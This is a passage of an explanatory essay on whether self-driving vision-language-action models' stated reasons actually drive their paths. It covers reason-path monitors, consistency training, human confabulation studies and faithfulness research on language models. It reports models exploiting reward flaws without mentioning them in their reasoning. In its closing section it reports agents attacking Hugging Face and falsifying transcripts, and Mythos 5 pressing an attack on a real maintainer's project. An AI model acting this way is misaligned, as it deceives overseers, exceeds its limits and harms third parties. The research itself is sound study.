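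Most of *CausalDriveBench* instead tested whether a model's path changes when a question changes the scene in words, for example by asking what would have happened if the light had been red. Alpamayo 1.5's path changed meaningfully in the right direction in 16.8 per cent of 1,000 cases and stayed essentially the same in 34 per cent. ORION's stayed the same in 98.7 per cent. The images still showed the original scene, so a model that relied on its cameras rather than the question would also have scored badly, even though relying on the cameras would usually be right in a moving car.

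### Taking the object out of the picture

A reason such as "slow down for the stopped truck" also contains a claim about the scene, and researchers can test it by removing the truck. Manalu and colleagues did this with AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. They identified the object named in the reason, marked it in every camera image that showed it, and used an image-editing program to fill in the background. Five people rated the results of three candidate programs, and the researchers chose the one with the highest average, 4.61 out of 5. It scored well partly because it also removed shadows and reflections that could have revealed the missing object. The edits were usable for 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA.

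The models then generated a new reason and a new path. None of the new reasons treated the missing object as present, which suggests that the text depends on the images. The paths, however, did not always change with the reasons. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's reason changed from nudging right past a stopped truck to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, while its path stayed about the same. The paper doesn't report how many such cases there were.

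Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, used an image generator to add hazards such as a fire, an oncoming car or a falling cyclist to 66 recorded scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's reason responded properly to the hazard in 16.9 per cent of cases, and its path did so in 15.4 per cent. Both responded in a way that matched in only 4.6 per cent. In one scene with a cyclist, the written plan was to yield, but the path steered without slowing down. The model had never trained on generated images, so the low scores may be due as much to the pictures as to its driving. But the reason and the path often responded in different scenes, so the reason does not seem to determine the path.

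### Useful reasons and faithful ones

Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model arrived at its action. They compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes, and an annotator judged whether the reasons fitted the scene. The paths often improved even when the reasons stayed the same or got worse.

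Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested whether reasons are useful by leaving them out of training. They built about 50,000 training examples from nuPlan's recorded drives, using reasons that GPT-4.1 wrote when given the path the human driver actually took. They then trained versions of the same model that differed in whether they received reasons, images, or a written summary of the car's speed, past positions and route.

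| What the model had | Driving score over 3 seconds (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Images, summary and reasons | 92.4 |
| Images and summary, no reasons | 92.6 |
| Summary only | 92.5 |
| Images and reasons, no summary | 79.2 |

Neither the reasons nor the images made a difference. The short test helps explain this, because most cars carry on roughly as they were over three seconds, so a model can score well by continuing the car's past movement. NVIDIA found larger benefits from reasons in difficult scenes over six seconds, where past movement is a poorer guide. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how these models take shortcuts, but weaker evidence of whether reasons could ever matter.

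Song and colleagues also tested the shortcut directly. When they added a sideways speed equal to a tenth of the car's forward speed to the summary, two models' paths ended 8.7 and 7.6 metres to the side, more than the width of a lane. When they mirrored the car's past movement from left to right, the planned direction reversed every time. One of the models often still generated a correct reason for steering left along a left-hand curve while its path went right, so an investigator with only the text would have looked for the fault in the wrong place.

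### Checking the words against the path

Software could watch for disagreement between the reason and the path while the car is driving. Yu and colleagues built three such monitors and tested them on the 100 sensible reasons they had collected from Alpamayo 1.5, in which people had found 26 mismatches. The first monitor uses fixed rules and a dictionary of 200 phrases to translate the reason into simple actions. The second gives the reason and the path's positions to a language model, which scores how well they match from 1 to 5. The third also gives the language model the car's position relative to its lane, calculated from a detailed map.

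| Monitor | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, path only | 18 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, path and lane position | 21 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, path and lane position | 23 | 16 |

Lane position helps because without it a monitor cannot tell a nudge from a bend, which is also why the endpoint was a poor test. Qwen3.5-4B is small enough that a carmaker could conceivably run it in a vehicle, and with lane position it balanced catches and false alarms better than the much larger Opus did without. The poor result for fixed rules raises a concern about NVIDIA's training, which used a similar kind of rule to reward agreement between reasons and paths. If such rules miss two-thirds of the mismatches that people notice, a model can earn the reward even when its words and path disagree.

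A mismatch is an imperfect sign of danger. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 matching ones. The best monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. On a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, the monitors that used lane position flagged seven to ten, depending on the language model.

These tests left out the third of the reasons that were already wrong, but a monitor in a real car would have to deal with those too. Of these 50 wrong reasons, 43 referred to something the images did not support, such as a car ahead that was really in the next lane. Reasons for changing lane were acceptable in only 16 of 42 cases. The monitor would also have missed the wall crash, because "road ahead is clear" matches a path straight ahead.

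A monitor could instead watch for reasons that change when they shouldn't. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers degraded Alpamayo-R1's camera images with noise, fog and extreme light. When the written reason changed as a result, the path moved 5.3 times as far as when the reason stayed the same (21.8 metres against 4.1). This does not prove that the reason steers the path, because bad images can disturb both at once, and the researchers did not get these figures by editing the text alone. Even if it doesn't move the path, a changed reason is still a useful warning that the path may be unreliable.

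### Training the words and the path to agree

Foutter and colleagues tried to fix the problem in training. Their own planner generates a description of the scene, a justification, a decision and then a path. They trained a second model, which they call Pinocchio, to check five links between these parts: whether the description fits the images, the justification fits the description, the decision fits the justification, and the path fits both the decision and the justification. During reinforcement learning, the planner earned

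reward = − displacement error + the sum, over the five links, of λ × log(probability that the link is consistent)

where λ sets how much each link counts. The probability comes from Pinocchio, and its logarithm falls steeply as the probability approaches zero, so one glaring contradiction costs a lot. A small extra reward kept the text in the right format. The researchers tested the planner on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training it on scenes from the United States.

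| Training | All five links consistent | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Reward for the path | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Reward for reasons like an expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Reward for the path and from Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

Pinocchio's reward produced the most consistent reasons but slightly less accurate paths. The gain over rewarding expert-like reasons was modest, at 3.9 percentage points on German scenes and 2.4 on American ones. Pinocchio also had some advantage in the test, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both labelled the examples it learned from and marked the final results, so it could score higher by learning Gemini's habits. Gemini's marks aren't arbitrary, though, as it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87 to 95 per cent of the links.

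In the 66 scenes with added hazards, the new planner responded properly in both its written reason and its path in five scenes (7.6 per cent), compared with three (4.6 per cent) for Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers describe this as 1.6 times better, but the difference is two scenes.

They acknowledge that consistency doesn't prove the stated reason produced the path. If it did, every link would be consistent, but every link can also be consistent when the path came from somewhere else. ORION's words, for example, closely matched its speed, but there was no sign that their meaning mattered. The retrained planner would have to go through the KAIST test, with edited reasons and paraphrases, before anyone could say that training had made its reasons steer the car. This kind of training may also be risky if it succeeds. Uber's researchers point out that a model that follows its text closely will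 also follow mistakes in the text, which is how the simulated pedestrians were harmed.

### Turning the text up or down

Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, accept that the text is sometimes wrong and adjust how much it counts. At each step in which Alpamayo's action expert improves its path, they calculate the adjustment twice, once with the reason and once without it, and combine the two:

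new values = old values + δ × (adjustment without the reason + w × the difference the reason makes)

Here δ is the step size and w is the weight of the written reason. At w = 1 the model works as NVIDIA released it, at w = 0 the written reason has no influence, and at w = 2 its influence doubles. They also trained a small controller to choose w separately for each step. To train it, they tried every available weight at a given step, finished the path with each one and scored the results against what the human driver did.

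They drove Alpamayo 1.5 through 300 scenes in AlpaSim. It passed a scene if it caused no collision and stayed on the road.

| Weight of the text | Scenes passed (of 300) | Collisions at fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reason removed) | 243 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 254 | 10 |
| 1 (as released) | 252 | 13 |
| Chosen at each step | 262 | 7 |

In scenes rebuilt from real roads, Alpamayo 1.5 had more collisions when its written reasons were removed, which is more evidence that the text affects its driving. Halving the text's influence did no harm and may have helped slightly. The controller did best, but each version drove each scene only once, so a few of those ten extra passes could be luck. On a Waymo benchmark in which people rate possible paths, Alpamayo 1.5 with the controller scored 8.135, compared with 8.079 for the best previously published method.

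Better driving does not make the reasons better explanations. If the weight given to a reason varies, the same sentence could strongly affect the car's driving in one scene and barely affect it in the next. Nobody reading the log could tell which had happened unless the car also stored the weights.

The same arithmetic could be useful to investigators, though. After the wall crash, they could rerun the decision at 40 metres with the same images and random numbers, once with the text at full weight and once without it. If both paths hit the wall, the words "road ahead is clear" made no difference, and the fault would lie in how the network processed the images. If only the path with the text hit the wall, the sentence helped to cause the crash. Investigators could then rerun the decision with a few paraphrases to see whether the meaning was responsible or just the wording. They would still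 have to find out why the model generated that sentence in front of a wall.

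## Whether a system can report on its own past decision

Two weeks after the crash, an investigator could load the recording into a driving VLA such as Alpamayo, type "why did you drive into the wall?" and get a fluent reply within seconds, but that reply might not give the real reason.

That reply would come from a new computation. When the car was 40 metres from the wall, the network took about a tenth of a second to turn its camera images into a path, then overwrote its intermediate results when it made the next decision. The weights are fixed once training ends, so driving doesn't change them. Alpamayo 1.5 normally takes in only the last 0.4 seconds of images, so half a second after a decision, its input no longer includes the images used to make it. A program asked about the crash two weeks later can use only the data that somebody saved.

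### Four ways of asking afterwards

| What investigators have | What produces the reply | What the reply is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons that the car wrote and saved before the crash | The car's own network, at the time | The text that the network generated before anyone knew there would be a crash |
| The saved inputs and internal numbers, and the same software version | The same network, run again | What that network does with those inputs |
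| Only the log | Another model, such as a general chatbot | What the log supports, mixed with what the model has learned about crashes in general |
| The log, and software that the company has since updated | A changed network | How the new version handles the scene |

Courts often give more weight to a note made at the time than to a recollection, because the writer could not yet know what would matter. Saved reasons have the same advantage, though the tests on driving models show that a sentence produced before the path can still have little effect on it. The network also picks each word from several likely ones, usually with some randomness, so the saved sentence is one of many it could have produced for the same images. If "road ahead is clear" appears in 19 of 20 reruns, the network consistently missed the wall. If it appears in only three and the other 17 produce a sentence about an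 obstacle, the saved sentence was unusual, and an engineer who had only the log would misjudge how often the fault occurs.

Investigators can rerun a decision without having saved every internal number. Given the inputs, weights, settings and random numbers, the software recalculates the rest, apart from small rounding differences between processors. Alpamayo's action expert starts each path from 64 pairs of random numbers. Storing those for ten decisions a second would take about 18 megabytes an hour. Storing only the seed, the single number from which a program can regenerate them, would take far less. A few saved internal numbers would still help investigators confirm that the rerun reproduced the original decision rather than a similar one.

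Once investigators can rerun the decision exactly, they can change one fact at a time and see whether the car's path changes. Asking the network a question is different, because the network takes the old inputs and the question and generates likely words. Its reply could in principle draw on the stored results of the original decision, but the network could also compose a reason from the images, as any onlooker would, and the wording could be the same either way.

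In Alpamayo, the language model that answers questions has no access to part of the driving decision. The action expert uses the language model's stored results, but in the published design it sends nothing back. The language model's reply can therefore draw on the images and the written reason, but not on the calculation that turned them into a path. AutoVLA generates its text and path as one sequence, so a later reply can at least draw on the stored results for both.

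A model that has only the log must infer what happened, as an expert witness who wasn't there would. It can be very useful for sifting hours of data, and a person can check each thing it cites against the log. Asking "why did you swerve?" instead of "why did the car swerve?" may get a reply in the first person, but that doesn't make it a report of the model's own decision. To find out how much of the account comes from the log, investigators could alter the log. If they change the distance at which the software recognised the wall from 12 metres to 40 and the model still gives late recognition as the cause, it is describing a typical crash rather than what the log records.

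Updated software is the easiest case to overlook, because the company may still call the product by the same name. Suppose the new version recognises the pale wall at 41 metres and stops. If asked "would you have hit the wall?", it would answer no, which is correct for the new version but not for the one that crashed. The result helps a regulator decide whether the update fixed the fault, but it is poor evidence about what caused the crash. A manufacturer could easily keep every version it releases and log which one was driving, since the files are small enough to store. Alpamayo 1.5, for example, has about 10.5 billion weights, which take up 21 gigabytes at two bytes each.

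### What people can report

A human driver who explains a swerve to a police officer an hour later is also composing the explanation at that point, from memory. Psychologists have found that people can explain their actions fluently without any access to the actual causes.

The best-known evidence is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), a review by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their own experiments, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

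In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions that seemed unrelated. Learning a pair such as "ocean" and "moon" was meant to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Pairs like this raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box.

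Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in these situations apply a common theory about what usually causes what, rather than looking inward. The theory is often right, which is why nobody notices. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having participants read a job application from a young woman and rate her on several qualities. The researchers varied details such as her looks, her grades and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The participants then judged how much each detail had influenced them. Except for ratings of her intelligence, their judgments bore almost no relation to the actual effects. They did closely match the guesses of outsiders who hadn't read the application and were only asked how such details might affect somebody.

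If the person who made a decision explains it no better than an informed outsider, asking that person tells us nothing more about the cause. The same comparison works for a machine, and researchers have since used versions of it on language models.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues went further in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), by asking people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. In some trials the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three others, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed 13 per cent of the swaps at once. Even when the researchers counted every later sign of suspicion,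 participants had detected no more than 26 per cent.

People explained the swapped faces in about as much detail, and with about as much emotion and confidence, as their real choices. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually picked wore none. This is called choice blindness. It shows that nobody can tell from the wording whether an explanation is for a real choice or a swapped one, which was also the difficulty with the invented pedestrian in the wall crash. It doesn't prove that people's reasons for their real choices are also invented.

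Both experiments used choices that hardly mattered, such as which stockings were better, so their results may not apply to a driver about to hit a wall. Nisbett and Wilson also allowed that people know a good deal that outsiders don't, including what they were paying attention to, what they felt and what they were trying to do. "Were you looking at the road?" is therefore a better question for a driver than "why didn't you brake?" K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people report more reliably when they think aloud during a task than when they explain themselves later. That gives some support to saving a car's reasons as it drives, although a person thinking aloud reports thoughts that are occurring anyway, while a driving VLA generates its sentences because its makers trained it to.

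Investigators could adapt the photograph trick by giving the driving model the scene from the crash with a path it never chose, such as one that stops 20 metres short of the wall, and asking why it chose that path. If it gave a sensible reason for stopping, they would know that it composes reasons for whatever path it receives, and they should give no weight to its reason for the path it actually took.

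### Norvig's remark and the double standard

Peter Norvig compared machine explanations with human ones at an event in Sydney in 2017. Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* reported his view that asking people for their reasons doesn't reveal how they decided: "They make a decision first, and then you ask". He suggested that machine learning might end up working the same way, with one system trained to give an answer and a second trained to take the first one's input and generate an explanation. Ehsan and colleagues were building a very similar system for Frogger at about the same time.

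Norvig gave the example of a bank that tells a rejected loan applicant there was too little collateral, when the real reason may have been skin colour. One explanation can't settle which it was, but a large number of decisions might, because bias shows up across many cases. He wanted both explanations and this check. The check fits his earlier warning that a court would not accept averages, provided that the other cases resemble the one in dispute. We would learn much more about the wall crash from a record of how the same software handled 200 other pale walls than from a general accident rate.

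If people can't explain themselves reliably, it may seem unfair to demand that machines do. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan worried that regulators were holding automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimated how transparent human decision-makers are. People justify what they do by citing their beliefs and aims, and they aren't expected to describe their neurons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues concluded that explanations of automated decisions should take a similar form instead of describing the system's internal architecture.

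Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022) that algorithms should be more transparent than people in some kinds of situation. They named automated transport as an area where this double standard matters.

The wall crash supports Zerilli and colleagues' view of the form the answer should take. "The software took the pale wall for open road" resembles an explanation in terms of belief, and it is the kind of answer that investigators hope for. But such explanations work between people partly because people have similar minds. Someone who learns that low sun dazzled a driver knows roughly when it might happen again, and to whom, but learning that a network took a wall for a road doesn't tell them whether it would do the same with a white lorry or a pale wall at noon. To find that out, engineers have to look below the level of belief or run more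 tests.

A mistake in a car's software also matters more than one driver's mistake because a whole fleet may run the same software. Courts accept a driver's word partly because they can't put the driver back in the same moment with the sun higher to see whether the driver would act differently. Anyone who has the software and the recording can run roughly that test on a car, so a rule that required only the kind of answer a person could give would leave out the better evidence.

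The strongest reason for a single standard is that a stricter one could lead to more deaths. If regulators kept a car off the road until its maker could explain every decision, and the car was safer than human drivers, more people would die during the delay. That is a serious objection to demanding full explanations before release, but a much weaker one to demanding a recording, a software version and access to both after a crash.

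Investigators don't take people's word for what happened in a crash. The NTSB checked the Tempe operator's account against other records. The same standard would mean checking a car's account against all the other available evidence, and there is much more of it for a car. Cars would be checked more closely than people only because there is more to check against, just as police expect more from a crash with camera footage than from one without.

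### When language models explain themselves

Driving models are closely related to ordinary language models, which researchers have questioned more thoroughly. Experiments with language models can't show what a driving model would do, but they are the best available evidence on whether networks of this kind can report why they did something.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two models that write out their reasoning before answering. They gave each model the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, or data about the question that included the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly caused the switch, and the researchers corrected for answers that changed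 by chance. They then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in only 25 per cent of these cases on average, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. The averages fell to 20 and 29 per cent for hints that a model arguably shouldn't have used, such as an answer apparently obtained without permission. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it, so investigators can't assume that a long explanation is candid.

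The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw let them score points without solving the problem. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time. This is the worst case for a crash log, because the reasoning was saved in full from the start and still usually left out the flaw that the models were exploiting.

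These models were from early 2025, and a multiple-choice question is easy enough that a model can use a hint without writing anything down. A task that needs long reasoning may force a model to write out more of its real process. Choosing a path is closer to answering a multiple-choice question in this respect, since Alpamayo can still produce a path when its stated reason is deleted.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published the same year by other Anthropic researchers, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of the model's internal features estimated the total, another computed the last digit, 5, from 6 + 9, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens.

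The model's explanation was a good description of how people add. The model probably learned it from the many explanations of addition in its training text, and learned to do sums separately, by being trained to get them right. The researchers' tracing method uses a simplified stand-in for the network and gave them a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the details of the two routes could be wrong. Even so, their findings are hard to reconcile with the model carrying the 1.

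Alpamayo similarly learned to drive from recordings but to give reasons from sentences written by labellers, so its reasons may also be a good description of how people drive.

### Can a model detect its own state?

Neither experiment shows that self-report is impossible. Other researchers have tested whether any of it reflects what happens inside the model, with mixed results.

One method repeats Nisbett and Bellows's comparison with outsiders. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of how the first one behaved. The first model predicted itself more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it had some information its behaviour did not reveal. The same survey describes an experiment by Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald that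 found no such advantage. They asked models for judgments about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared these with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used a more direct test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern in a model's internal numbers for a concept, added that pattern during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It gave no false positives in 100 control trials with nothing injected.

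Another of Lindsey's experiments, which resembles choice blindness in reverse, comes closest to the question of past decisions. He inserted an out-of-place word into a model's reply as though the model had produced it, then asked whether the word was intended. The model usually answered that it was an accident. When he also added the pattern for that word to the model's internal numbers from before the reply, the model more often answered that the word was intended, sometimes with a made-up reason. The answer therefore depended on stored numbers from an earlier moment and not only on the visible text, which is what an investigator needs. But tampering with those numbers was enough to produce a false account.

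An injected concept is artificial, and detecting one in five is a long way from explaining a decision. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out four conditions, adapted from Lindsey's definition, for counting a report as introspective:

- The report describes the internal state correctly.
- The report depends on that state, so that changing the state would change the report.
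- The influence stays inside the network, and the model isn't working out its state by reading its own earlier output.
- The report comes from a representation of the state, not from a direct translation of the state into words.

The experiments in that paper altered a model's internal numbers without changing the visible text, and the model's reports changed accordingly. For a crash, the first two conditions matter most. A report that directly translated the car's state would be good enough for an investigator, as long as the translation was correct.

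Researchers have had less success with models whose weights are public. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), Emilio Ferrara changed parts of a model's internal computation and asked the model about the change. He compared its answers with those from runs in which he changed nothing, runs with random disturbances of the same impact, and an observer that received only the visible output. The models contained the information needed to detect the change, but their answers did not reflect it. One model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, though its confidence in that answer varied. Using confidence alone to pick the altered run from a pair would be right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

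*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026) found a similar result with an injected state that stood for pain. The state changed the model's behaviour, and a separate program could still detect it in the model's internal numbers at the point where the answer formed. After training, the model could name the state without error. Without that training, it reported the state no more often than in the controls, except with one way of asking, where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

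The conflict with Lindsey's results may come from differences between the models. He found that the most capable ones he tested did best, and models with public weights tend to lag behind the leading companies' own. On either set of results, crash investigators who have the car's internal numbers would do better to examine them directly than to question the model. A program trained to detect walls in those numbers might find one at 40 metres even though the saved text was "road ahead is clear". That would place the fault somewhere between the cameras and the planned path, but it would not prove that the planner could have used the signal.

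### Training a model to report

Engineers could also try to teach a car to give better reports. In work published in 2025, Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats or loans according to randomly generated preferences. A model might have to give ceiling height a lot of weight and the neighbourhood very little, for example. The researchers then asked how heavily the model weighed each feature, and could check the answers because they had set the preferences. The reports matched the real preferences to a useful degree. Further training on reporting made them more accurate, including for choices that this training had not covered.

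Carmakers could adapt the idea by removing one object at a time from recorded scenes and noting which removals change the car's path. If removing the cyclist changes the path and removing the parked van doesn't, the correct explanation is the cyclist. Training the model on millions of such examples would teach it to describe its own decisions. Alpamayo's training sentences describe human drivers, so nobody could check them against what the model itself used.

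A system might still learn to report its state accurately without the report depending on that state. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) takes up this concern, which Morris and Plunkett themselves raised. The network may develop a parallel route to the same answer. In a car, one route might lead from the images to the path, and another from the same images to the sentence "slowing for the cyclist". The two would agree in almost every test because they share a starting point. They would be most likely to disagree in a strange scene, such as a pale wall in low sun, where one route fails and the other doesn't, so this kind of report is least trustworthy in events like crashes.

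To test whether a report comes from the decision itself or from a parallel route, engineers would have to change the internal numbers that feed the car's path, leave the images alone, and check whether the report changes too. Published work on driving models has edited sentences and images, as the KAIST team did, but self-report training of this sort would also need edits to the internal numbers.

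### Two inquiries in 2026

Two inquiries into AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, have had to rely on these kinds of evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how about 700 OpenAI agents came to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. From about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, three outside researchers concluded that the main aim seemed to be finding out how an automated scorer worked, which a list of commands might not have revealed. But agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, and there was so much text that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute also used replays and direct questions to investigate Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had tried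 to get malicious code into a real software project during a security test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work and added evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four such additions, the model, when asked directly, answered more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. Even with 16, it continued the attack in every run. Anthropic ran its own replays, and according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), a warning in the model's notes cut the share of runs that began the attack from 83 to 13 per cent. Once an attack was under way, explicit evidence that the developers were real raised the share of runs that abandoned it only from 2 to 5 per cent. The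 replays thus showed which information changed the model's behaviour and at what point, while its answers to questions were a poor guide to what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues found the written reasoning crucial to understanding the incident, but both the reasoning and the answers came from the model under investigation, and they acknowledged that it was unclear how to verify either.
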